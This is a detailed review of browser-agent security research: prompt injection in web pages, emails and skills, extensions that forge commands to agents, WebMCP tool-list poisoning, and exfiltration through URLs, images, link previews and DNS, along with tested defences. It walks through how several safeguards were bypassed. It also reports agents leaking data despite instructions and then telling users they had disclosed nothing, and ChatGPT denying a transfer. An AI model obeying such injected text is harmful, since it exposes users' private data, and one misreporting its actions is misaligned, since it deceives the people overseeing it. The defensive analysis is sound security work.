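In the 2026 conference paper *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues tested injection attacks on two open-source products, the browser BrowserOS and the extension Nanobrowser. They took 100 ordinary web tasks, such as editing a forum post, and planted text in the pages that told the agent to go to an address the attacker chose. The injections succeeded 89% of the time against BrowserOS and 52% against Nanobrowser.

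The difference comes partly from how the two products plan. Both have a planner, which decides the next stage of the task, and a navigator, which chooses the clicks and keystrokes. BrowserOS showed the web page to both the planner and the navigator. Nanobrowser showed it only to the navigator, so hostile text on the page could not influence the planner.

Lee and colleagues then tested a defence that hid web content from the planner in BrowserOS too, and had a second language model compare every action with the plan, the user's request and the earlier actions. No injection succeeded against either product. In BrowserOS, hiding the page from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attempts, and the second model caught the other 15. With the defence, BrowserOS completed 14 of 100 tasks, down from 20, and Nanobrowser completed 29, up from 27. The BrowserOS loss, which Lee and colleagues call modest,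 is nearly a third of the tasks it completed without the defence, though with only 100 tasks it could be due to chance. They had adapted the injections to get past the products' existing protections, but not to fool the second model.

All of these injections asked for a single action. When Lee and colleagues tried injections that needed several actions in a row, every one failed. This makes script-running tools look more dangerous, because a script can carry out many steps in one tool call, although the study didn't test such a tool. In Zenity's theft, the model had to be fooled into making only one call. Ordinary code then listed the messages, opened each one, extracted the text and sent it, so the attack didn't depend on the model following the plan through every step.

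The failures may be due more to weak agents than to a lasting limit. An agent that completes only a quarter of its legitimate tasks will also struggle to complete an attacker's. Even so, a single action can be enough to steal private text if the agent visits an address that contains it.

### Extensions that give the agent orders

If the agent's own software will deliver a malicious browser extension's command as the user's, the extension doesn't need prompt injection to make the model treat hostile text as coming from the user.

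The Claude in Chrome extension accepts commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. LayerX, a browser security company, found that the extension checked whether a message came from that origin but not which code had sent it, so another extension could send Claude any prompt by running a script on claude.ai. LayerX used this flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, to get around confirmation requests and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. LayerX says the attacking extension needs no permissions, although it must be able to run a script on claude.ai.

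In May 2026 Anthropic limited outside callers of Claude in Chrome to a fixed set of tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security could still trigger these nine tasks, which included reading Gmail, Google Docs and the user's calendar, from a rival extension. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude in Chrome started a task when the user clicked on it but never checked whether the click was real. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the May fix restricted the tasks an extension could request without restricting which extensions could make requests.

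The flaw scored 7.7 out of 10 for severity in the default mode, where the user still had to click on an approval box, and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, TechRadar reported. A forged task that reads Gmail only brings the mail into Claude's context, so the attacker still needs a way to get it out.

Forever Security, a firm that studies browser extensions, extended the idea to five products in September. In all five, the part of the agent inside the browser accepts instructions from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet, which relays them from the vendor's servers. An extension with two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use, could put its own code into that page and send the agent instructions. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists what this made possible.

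| Product | Control the agent | Read local files | Take screenshots | Use camera and microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | No |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings on the other three come from Forever Security's own account. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported further work by the same firm, showing that an extension that controlled claude.ai could run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. It did this through Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Claude's desktop app. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design.

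All of these attacks need a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and The Hacker News described the September findings as demonstrations, with no known use by criminals. An extension with permission to read Gmail could steal mail without an agent. But an agent can let an extension that controls only the vendor's page take control of every site where the user is logged in.

Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness that a web page can exploit without an extension. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, runs each site in a separate process so an attacker who takes over one process can't reach other sites. Agentic products add a trusted background process, which passes the user's requests to the model. In the two browsers and seven extensions Lee and colleagues studied, this process didn't check where a request came from. A page that had taken over its own process could send a request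 that looked like the user's.

Eight of the nine products would then read content from other sites for the attacker. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a conference submission site where the victim was logged in, summarised the victim's unpublished paper, and sent the abstract to the attacker in a web address. Unlike the injections, these forged requests could involve many steps, because the agent treated them as the user's own task.

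The attack also exposed user queries, which ordinary page scripts can't reach. In seven of the nine products, a page that had taken over its own process could get the chat history, either from storage or through the agent. In seven, such a page could also get the API key used to bill the user for model access.

To take over a process, an attacker must exploit a memory bug in the browser, which is much harder than writing a hostile email. Lee and colleagues used an old version of Chromium with known bugs, so an up-to-date browser would have stopped their demonstration. But they count an average of at least one suitable Chrome bug every two months between 2023 and 2025. After their report, BrowserOS redesigned its software to send the user's requests to a small server on the user's own computer. That server also didn't check who sent a request, so an ordinary web page could send it commands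 without a memory bug.

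## Tools and tool results that bring their own JavaScript

A script-running tool lets the agent put code into a page, whereas a page-registered tool runs JavaScript that the website supplied in advance, and the agent supplies only the arguments. The model never sees this code, so it can't judge whether the code looks harmful and refuse the call. Some chat programs also run JavaScript that arrives in a tool's result.

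### How a web page offers tools to an agent

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page register tools for AI agents and declare what each tool is for. According to an overview by Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for web developers, this should make an agent faster and more reliable than if it had to work out from the page what each button and field does. The tools have much the same format as MCP tools.

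*WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, describes five steps:

1. The page's JavaScript registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description, a schema for the arguments and a function to run.
2. The agent asks the browser for the page's current tools and receives the names, descriptions and schemas.
3. The model writes a tool call with arguments that fit the schema.
4. The browser runs the function inside the page, with the user's login, and passes it the arguments.
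5. The function returns a result, which goes into the agent's context.

Suppose a user has logged in to an online pharmacy and types "I'm ten weeks pregnant and get migraines, find me something safe for under £10". The pharmacy's page has registered a product search tool with one argument, which the schema describes as "what the customer needs, with any relevant details". The model calls the tool with "migraine relief, safe at ten weeks of pregnancy, under £10". The browser runs the pharmacy's function, which searches the catalogue and returns some products.

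That single call ran the function and gave it most of the query, whereas a customer searching by hand might have typed only "migraine tablets". The function could also save the text it received under the customer's name or send it to an advertising company, and the agent would still get the same list of products.

Legitimate tools often need personal data too. In a demonstration from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a tool for booking a consultation requires the user's name and email address as arguments.

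The proposal comes from a community group of W3C, the web's main standards body, and may still change. As of early November 2026, Chrome and Edge were running public trials, and Firefox and Safari had not settled their positions. ChatGPT's desktop app already uses the system in its built-in browser, and OpenAI calls the tools "site tools" (*Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*). The shopping platform Shopify has deployed WebMCP tools in its shops and checkout (*Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout*, 2026).

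Chrome limits which origins can provide or use tools. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), the current description of Chrome's version, states that a frame from another origin cannot register tools unless the surrounding page permits it. Other origins also can't see or call a page's tools unless the page names them. An advert in its own frame therefore has no access by default. But many sites load advertising or analytics scripts straight into the page, where they run with the page's own origin.

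### Poisoning the tool list

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do after taking over one of those outside scripts. The script either replaced one of the site's tools or added a new one. (This is a different team from Lee, Keum and colleagues, who wrote *Site Isolation is Dead*.)

The agents had four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out at a shop and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. The tool sent the data as soon as the agent called it.

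| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a tool under the real tool's name before the site does | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Remove the real tool and take over its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Add a tool whose description claims it is a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Bury that claim in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
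| Take or replace a name and add a "required step" description | 78% | 35% | 70% | 85% |

Registering first works because the draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, requires the browser to reject a second tool with the same name. The agent then sees a tool with the expected name and can't tell that the function behind it belongs to someone else. A better model doesn't help much. The attack also succeeded every time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older.

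These takeovers usually broke the user's task, but only because the researchers' malicious tool did not return what the next step needed. Lee, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could return a convincing success message. The agent would then continue the task, and the user would have less reason to notice the attack.

The description attacks leave the site's own tools in place, so the task usually finishes normally. Their success depends more on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 called the extra tool 38% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-5.4 called it slightly more often than GPT-4o (78% against 72%). The percentages appear to come from 40 runs per model, so a gap of a few points means little. No model called an added tool with a neutral name and description.

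WebMCP tools can also carry hints about their behaviour, such as a "read-only" hint for tools that change nothing. In a small test on one task, with this hint alone, agents called a malicious tool named like an audit log in 87% of runs on average. In the larger test across all four tasks, a differently named tool with the hint succeeded only 6% of the time, so the effect of the hint by itself is unclear. The hint also doesn't cover where the arguments go, so a tool that changes none of the shop's data can still send the user's words to another company.

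Lee, Chang and colleagues call the attack "mid-session tool injection", but the evidence that it works mid-session is mixed. In a separate timing test, replacing a tool always worked if the script did it before the agent started, but never once the agent had read the tool list, even before the first call. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the replacement supposedly happened during the task and still succeeded 94% of the time.

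The success of adding a persuasive description depended less on timing. It worked in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data had entered the context, and in 28% when the tool appeared just before the final step. From Chrome 160, a page can request that agents wait up to ten seconds while it finishes registering its tools. This should help agents get the full list, but it may also give a slow-loading malicious script more time.

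The experiments ran the agent outside the browser and used a polyfill, which is JavaScript code that supplies a feature the browser lacks. Chrome's own version of the feature may behave differently.

The researchers also tested two simple rules enforced outside the model. One rejected any tool that reused an existing tool's name but came from a different origin, and the other restricted the arguments that third-party tools could receive. Together they cut every success rate in the table to zero. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

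This result depends on knowing which tools belong to third parties, information the researchers simulated. In a real browser, a third-party script loaded into the page has the same origin as the site's own code, so a rule based on origin can't tell them apart.

### What the script gains from the agent

Even without an agent, a compromised script on a shop's page can do the same damage as cross-site scripting, such as recording what the user types into the card form. If the script uses a fake checkout tool to steal a delivery address, it may gain nothing, because it could have copied the address from the page. The success rates in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* don't separate data the script could have copied from the page from data that only the agent had.

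More importantly, the attacker gains access to the agent's context. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides for the WebMCP group, Huang (2025) of Microsoft assumes that agents may know the user's identity, browsing history and payment information, and may carry context between websites. A page's scripts can't normally read any of this, but a malicious tool receives whatever the model copies into the tool's arguments.

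In the pharmacy example, a compromised script could learn about the pregnancy even though the user never typed it into the page. It might also get details from an email the agent had read earlier, if the tool's description gave the model a reason to include them. ContextLeak showed that a description can make a model copy nearly a whole query, but its tests did not use WebMCP.

The script can also put prompt injections in its tools' descriptions and results. An injected instruction might lead the agent to use its own tools on another site, where the script has no authority. The script could already put hostile text on the page for the agent to read, but tool descriptions are a more dependable route because the agent has to read them to choose a tool.

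### WebMCP-Phalanx

Two months later, the same researchers proposed a fuller defence in *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026). It combines a change to the browser with a second language model that inspects tools.

In the browser part, each script that registers a tool receives a credential that other scripts can't forge. A script must present the credential to remove or replace the tool. This reduced successful removal and replacement attacks from 20 out of 20 to none. It doesn't stop a malicious script that registers a tool name first, because that script receives a valid credential for the name.

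The browser part also gives each tool a trust label and watches what the tool does. If a tool is declared read-only but makes a network request, the browser marks the tool as untrusted. The request has gone out by then, so marking the tool can prevent later leaks but not the first one.

The second part uses two copies of the same model. A quarantined copy, which has no tools, checks tool descriptions and results for injections. Whatever passes this check goes to a privileged copy, which can call tools. The researchers put injections in tool descriptions and results and added the defences one at a time.

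| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, with suspect text removed by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Labels, with a quarantined model reading the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels gave almost no protection against injection because the malicious script had the page's own origin and a valid credential, so its tools looked trustworthy. Chrome's current tool list includes each tool's origin, but tools from the shop's script and the advertiser's script would be listed with the same origin.

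With the descriptions removed, the agents still had the tool names and often acted on them. The attack never succeeded when the malicious tool's name had nothing to do with the task, but it succeeded 70% of the time when the name sounded like an essential step.

The full defence seems to reduce task completion only modestly, but the researchers did not measure the effect precisely. Agents with the defence completed 56 of 80 tasks while under attack, compared with 61 of 80 in a test without attacks. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48), but the results are also compatible with a loss of about 20 percentage points. Lee, Chang and colleagues give no figures for added time or model use, though using a second model to inspect tool text must add some of both.

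The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and could see whether each attempt worked. This attacker got past the description check in 15 of 16 cases, typically after one rewrite, by moving the persuasive wording into the tool's name. The agent then called the tool before the inspection finished.

To fix this, the researchers recommend holding back every call until the inspection is complete, but they have not tested it. The draft specification limits tool names to 128 characters and allows only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and full stops. These rules block an example in Huang's slides, which hid an instruction between tags in a tool's name, but they still allow a name that sounds like a required step.

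Another experiment showed that a tool's result can cause harm even after the browser removes the tool. A tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with no defence and 70% of the time when the browser removed the old tool, because the instructions remained in the conversation. The rate fell to zero when Phalanx also stopped treating text returned by the tool as trusted.

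Phalanx still cannot identify which script on a page registered a tool. Lee, Chang and colleagues want browsers to record this and websites to declare which scripts they trust. Both would require changes to the standard, and the researchers have not tested either.

### What Chrome and OpenAI advise or do

Chrome for Developers (2026) assumes that a model alone can't reliably resist injection, so it advises agent builders to reject overlong tool results, restrict the agent to origins relevant to the task, and ask the user before actions that change something. It also recommends "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. One method puts the text between tags. A stronger one encodes the text in Base64 so that an attacker can't fake a closing tag, but this uses about a third more tokens.

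Restricting the agent to relevant origins does little to protect the pharmacy's customer, because the tool belongs to the site the customer chose. Chrome's advice on data minimisation is more useful. A separate model, called a critic, checks that the tool's arguments contain only the personal information the tool needs. It compares the user's request with the tool's name and arguments, without reading the page. Even a good critic might let the agent share the customer's pregnancy, since it affects which medicines are safe.

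Under the advice on confirmations, an agent should assume that a tool changes something "unless the tool description or annotations (readOnlyHint) clearly state otherwise". But a compromised script supplies its own description and annotations, so it can give the agent a reason not to ask the user for confirmation. Websites can also mark a tool as having serious consequences, such as a payment or a deletion, but an attacker has no reason to do that.

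Separate guidance for websites, also from Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends at most 500 characters for a tool description and 30 for a name, to avoid problems with agents' safeguards. An agent that enforced the 500-character limit would reject the 1,203-word description in the poisoning study. But the shorter descriptions in that study worked better, and a false claim that a tool is a required step fits easily into 500 characters.

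Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI treats the definitions and results of website tools as untrusted and puts every call through a safety review. Its usual rules for purchases, messages, deletions and permission changes also apply, and users can turn site tools off. Such a review can check the call's arguments but not what the page's function will do with them.

### Chat windows that run a tool's output

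A chat window in a browser is a web page, so the chat program turns tool results and the model's answers into HTML to display them. If it doesn't encode the text properly, a script hidden in a tool result runs with the chat site's origin.

This is cross-site scripting with a tool result as the source. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security for language models, connects it with a category that the security organisation OWASP calls "improper output handling". The attack can work if the model repeats the hostile text in its answer, or if the program displays the tool's result without involving the model, so the model doesn't have to obey an instruction.

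A script in the chat window can read the user's queries directly, because the conversation is on the page. It may also be able to use the user's account, including any tools connected to it.

Ordinary web security is fairly good at preventing this. Chat programs usually show tables, links and other formatting, so they can't encode everything, but they can remove all markup except a short list of harmless elements. This stops scripts but not every leak, because an allowed image can still carry data in its address, as the next section explains.

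Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat program, had a related flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-64496), in which the attacker controlled a model server rather than a tool. Its Direct Connections feature let users connect to outside model servers, which sent their answers as a stream of events. One type of event carried JavaScript, and the user's browser ran it in the chat page.

The malicious code could read the user's login token from the browser's storage and send it to the attacker, who could then take over the account. The attacker could also combine this with another feature of Open WebUI to run code on the machine hosting the program. Encoding the displayed text would not have helped, because the program treated the event as code from the start. The program failed to keep its own commands separate from data sent by an outside server.

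The attack worked only if Direct Connections, which was off by default, was enabled and the victim added the attacker's server. Open WebUI fixed the flaw in version 0.6.35.

### Widgets in sandboxed frames

Some tool results are supposed to contain JavaScript. MCP Apps, an extension of MCP, lets a tool supply an interactive widget, such as a map or a booking form, that the chat program shows in the conversation. ChatGPT's apps use this system, along with some features specific to ChatGPT. Removing the scripts would break the widgets, so the chat program has to confine the scripts instead.

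It does this with a sandboxed frame, in which the browser restricts what the embedded page can do. The widget has a different origin from the chat page, so the same-origin policy prevents its scripts from reading the conversation, the chat site's cookies or a stored login token. The chat program can also use a Content-Security-Policy, a set of browser rules covered in a later section, to limit which servers the widget contacts. If Open WebUI had run the outside server's code in such a frame, the code could not have read the login token.

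The widget can still exchange messages with the chat program. OpenAI's *Reference* lists the main ones. The chat program sends the widget the tool call's arguments and result. The widget can call an MCP tool directly, request that the chat program post a message in the conversation, or change information given to the model.

If the model put the user's query into the arguments, the widget receives the query despite running in a frame. For a tool on a remote server, this usually makes little difference because the server already received the same arguments when the agent called the tool. Blocking the widget's network access can't undo that disclosure.

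The user has to approve a tool call before either transfer happens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, when a tool needs confirmation, ChatGPT gives the widget the arguments only after the user approves the call. Otherwise the widget could read the arguments, and perhaps send them somewhere, while the user was still deciding.

A malicious widget can't read the rest of the conversation, but its messages to the chat program can add text to the model's context. If the model follows instructions in that text, it may call another tool and send that tool information that the widget can't read from inside its frame. To prevent this, the chat program has to treat the widget's messages as untrusted, like text from a web page.

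## The channels by which data leaves a session

An attacker can use private text only if a request sends it somewhere the attacker can read. Nearly every kind of outgoing request can do this. The last column of the table covers only what the user must do after giving the agent its task.

| Channel | Who sends the request | What the user sees | Is a click needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address parameters and paths | The user's browser or the model provider's server, depending on where the tool runs | A page opening in a tab, or at most a line in the agent's activity log | No, if the agent opens the address itself |
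| Images loaded on display | The program that displays the answer or message | Usually nothing, or a broken image | No, but an image in a message loads only when the user opens the message |
| Link previews | Usually the messaging company's server | The link, perhaps with a title and picture | No |
| Text entered in a page | The user's browser | The text, if the user is watching the tab | No, if the agent can press the submit button |
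| DNS lookups | The computer running the tool, through its network's DNS servers | Nothing, or a page that fails to load | No |
| Search queries | The user's browser or the provider's server | The search terms, if the product shows them | No |
| Requests made by running scripts | The browser that has the page open | Nothing outside the browser's developer tools | No |

### Private text in a web address

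A web address can hold data in its path or in the parameters after a question mark. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that a model may leak data this way without putting anything sensitive in the chat.

In its simplest test, Trail of Bits used a shared text file to make an agent put the user's name in a web address and open it. In a second test, the agent took the name from another website where the user was logged in, which worked because the agent's requests reused the user's cookies. In a third, the user had not told the agent where they were, but the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and sent that.

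Someone watching the screen might notice such a leak. Willison (2026) recounts a test in which researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, sent the agentic browser Fellou to a hostile page. Fellou then opened Gmail, read the subject line of a recent email and opened a URL containing that subject line, all in the user's own browser.

A leak is harder to notice when the provider's server makes the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with Gmail connected. Hidden text in an email made the agent find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. OpenAI's servers sent the request, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software on the user's computer might have no record of it. The discoverers reported that the attack succeeded in all their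 repeated tests.

### Images that load on display

Chat programs usually let a model format its answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images. When an answer includes an image, the program immediately requests it from the image's address. If the model has put private text in that address, the request sends the text to the server there, even if the agent has no tool for opening web pages.

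The best-known case is EchoLeak, which Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email could start the attack. The email repeated its instructions under headings on ordinary office subjects, such as staff leave, to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee asked about one of those subjects, Copilot added the email to its context alongside internal documents. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information available into an image's address.

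Four safeguards failed:

- Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI.
- Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but it didn't recognise a Markdown variant that puts the address on a separate line.
- A Content-Security-Policy let the browser load images only from listed servers. The list included Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.
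- Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email asked its "recipient" not to mention it.

Aim Labs first tried a link that the employee would have to click, then an image, and then found the Teams service. The resulting attack is called "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no known attacks on customers (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5.

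A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar leak in the enterprise search version of Copilot. It began with one click on a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained the attacker's text in place of the user's search query, and Copilot immediately acted on that text as a prompt. Copilot then searched the mailbox and put an email's subject line in the address of an image. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, which could help an attacker take over an account.

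To block images in answers, Microsoft wrapped each finished answer so that the browser would show any image code as plain text. But Copilot displays its answers while still writing them, and the browser requested the image before the wrapping took effect. The Content-Security-Policy allowed requests to Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches any image address it receives, so Bing's server sent the subject line to the attacker.

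Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too. Bing was already on the list of permitted servers that Ravia published in 2025, so this second route may well have been open when Microsoft closed the first. Both attacks depended on a permitted server that would contact other servers on request.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes a leak that needed no such relay, in an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account. The user uploaded a "skill", a file of instructions for a type of task, that they had found online. Five of its 81 lines were an injection. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent them a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site.

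According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before sending an email or a Teams message, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. Images in the message loaded when the user opened it, and their addresses contained pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone who had them download the files. An image address has room for only a little text, but a link was enough to expose a whole document.

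The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about half. PromptArmor ran the same injection with Claude Opus 4.7 selected, instead of letting Cowork choose between that model and Sonnet 4.6. Opus leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for documents the user had worked on. Administrators can block downloads of sensitive files, but then users can't open those files in Word or Excel.

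An attacker may not need a server. In another case Willison records, the mail program Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site. Google Forms is on that site and saves data that arrives in an image request. An email with injected instructions used this to copy the contents of dozens of other messages into the attacker's form. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

### Link previews

When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app usually fetches the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link whose address contains private text, that fetch leaks the text before the user clicks anything. Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had drawn attention to this by August 2024.

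PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (February 2026) tested the combinations of agent and app that people now use. OpenClaw, an agent that users can message from other apps, leaked data through Telegram in its default configuration. According to Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Microsoft Teams with agents built in Copilot Studio was also exposed, as were some Slack bots. Apostol adds that the messaging app's own server makes the request. A company monitoring its employees' traffic would therefore see only an ordinary chat message.

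PromptArmor also set up a public test site. A user has an agent post a link to the site, which records whether a preview request arrives and what data it carries. Users can report which agent and app they used. These reports can identify which combinations are exposed, but they don't measure how often an injection would get an agent to write such a link.

Link previews are probably the easiest channel to close. OpenClaw has a setting that turns them off in Telegram, and Slack lets an app opt out of them when it posts a message. But someone has to know to turn previews off, and the agent's developer and the messaging company can each reasonably think that is the other's job.

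### Text the agent types into a page

An agent that can fill in forms or post comments can leak data by entering it where an attacker can read it. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* demonstrated this in August 2025 on Perplexity's Comet. A Reddit comment hid instructions behind a spoiler tag. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, Comet looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code and opened Gmail to find it. According to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, it then posted the code in a Reddit comment, where the attacker could read it.

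Data could leak just as easily through many other sites where an agent can post. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) uses imitations of X, Discord, Google Forms and other sites as places where an agent might post what it had read elsewhere. A filter that checks only destinations has trouble catching these leaks, because the user may have sent the agent to that site.

The site can also obtain data without any injection. *GapLeak* (2026) considers an operator who controls only an ordinary web form that asks for a detail the user never supplied. Agents tend to continue a task rather than give up, so they may look for the missing detail elsewhere in the user's data. The detail may also concern someone else, such as a travelling companion or a person named as a reference.

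An agent may reveal private information through its actions, even if it never types that information. *AgentTell* (2026) gave browser agents private information on one site and a task on another, and explicitly told them not to disclose the information. There was no attacker, and the tasks did not require disclosure. The agents' actions still revealed the information in 61.1% of sessions. For example, an agent that has read about a pregnancy in the user's email might filter a clothes shop for maternity wear when asked to find a coat. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed nothing personal.

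### Leaks through reputable hosts

Trail of Bits also found ways to leak data without contacting a suspicious-looking server. One used DNS, the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address. The agent tried to open a non-existent subdomain of Wikipedia whose name began with the stolen data. The DNS lookup sent that data over the network, even though the page could not load.

The attacker doesn't run Wikipedia's name servers, so they must observe the lookup in transit, and Trail of Bits specifies that the traffic has to be unencrypted. Someone on the same public wifi might be able to do this, but a stranger elsewhere usually could not.

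DNS lookups under a domain the attacker controls don't have that limit. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that such lookups could carry data out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs Python code, because OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access from it but left DNS working. Once the user had pasted in a malicious prompt, or opened a customised version of ChatGPT with the same instructions built in, later messages could leak this way.

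In the demonstration, a "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT received a patient's lab results. It sent the patient's name and its own medical assessment to Check Point's server without asking for approval. When the user asked, ChatGPT denied having sent the data anywhere. Check Point says the model assumed the environment could not send data out, so it didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

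Another Trail of Bits test used Google Search. The agent searched for the private data together with terms almost nobody else would use, and the attacker could look for those terms in Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches that lead to their pages. On Instagram, when the user asked for a summary, a malicious direct message made the agent collect contact names or snippets of other messages. If the agent had a tool for interacting with the page, it could send the names or snippets to the attacker through Instagram's chat.

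Trail of Bits gives no success rates and doesn't name the products, so these tests show that the channels exist but reveal little about how reliable they are. Willison reports that other researchers have also extracted data through approved destinations. They got Claude to spell out a name one letter at a time through permitted links, and to upload files to Anthropic's servers under an attacker's account.

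### How often an undefended agent leaks

Most of these cases are demonstrations on a single product. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) instead ran one attack 480 times and counted the requests that reached the attacker's server. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, on a local machine. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The agent's software fetched the page automatically and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also contained a secret such as an API key.

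The researchers put the injection in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the injection asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

Data reached the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. Redirects made almost no difference. In 95% of the successful attacks the final answer was harmless, so a safety check limited to the answer would have missed them. This is somewhat expected, since the paper's sample injection contains only an instruction to make a web request and gives the model no reason to show the user the secret.

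Splitting the secret is a way around filters that inspect one request at a time. Four characters of an API key look much like the codes that ordinary software sends. Lan and colleagues measure the effect with Leak@k, the share of all runs in which sensitive data appears somewhere in the first k outgoing requests:

Leak@k = (runs with sensitive data in at least one of the first k requests) / (all runs)

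Leak@1 therefore considers only the first request. By the paper's definition, even a fragment of the secret counts.

| | Secret sent whole | Secret split in four |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which data reached the attacker | 238 of 240 (99%) | 185 of 240 (77%) |
| Leak@1 | 0.967 | 0.263 |
| Leak@3 | 0.967 | 0.158 |

Lan and colleagues report a 73% reduction in Leak@1, from 0.967 to 0.263. Part of this reduction comes from attacks that failed outright, because a small model often goes wrong partway through a task with several steps. Among only the runs that leaked, the drop is from about 97% to 34%.

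Even that figure is hard to interpret. If a fragment counts as a leak, the first piece of a split secret should register just as a whole secret does. The Leak@3 figure for split secrets can't be right under the stated definition, because any run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. Perhaps the detector recognised only longer pieces, or the two measures used different rules. Lan and colleagues also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but give no result for it. The experiment makes it plausible that splitting a secret hides the leak from simple filters, but it doesn't establish how often the attacker gets the whole secret.

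The paper also tested some defences on the easiest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Instructions to ignore commands in web content reduced leaks from 100% to 67%, and labelling the page's text as untrusted had no effect. A list of permitted domains and a rule against suspicious-looking addresses each blocked every attempt, but the rule rejects any path containing the word "collect", which appears in the paper's own sample attack.

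There were also no leaks with two filters that looked for secrets in addresses. The model attempted a leak in 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other, compared with 100% when there was no defence. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious text because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how a filter that acts on requests after the model makes them could have affected what it attempted.

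The researchers acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was visible in the context, the page's text was added unsanitised, and the system prompt explained little beyond how to call tools. Like Jia and colleagues, they suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable, but they tested only this model. The low success rates against Anthropic's newest models suggest that training can outweigh any such effect, although the Cowork injection still worked on Opus 4.7 every time. The 88% is a reasonable estimate for a small, unprotected model but a poor one for a current commercial product.

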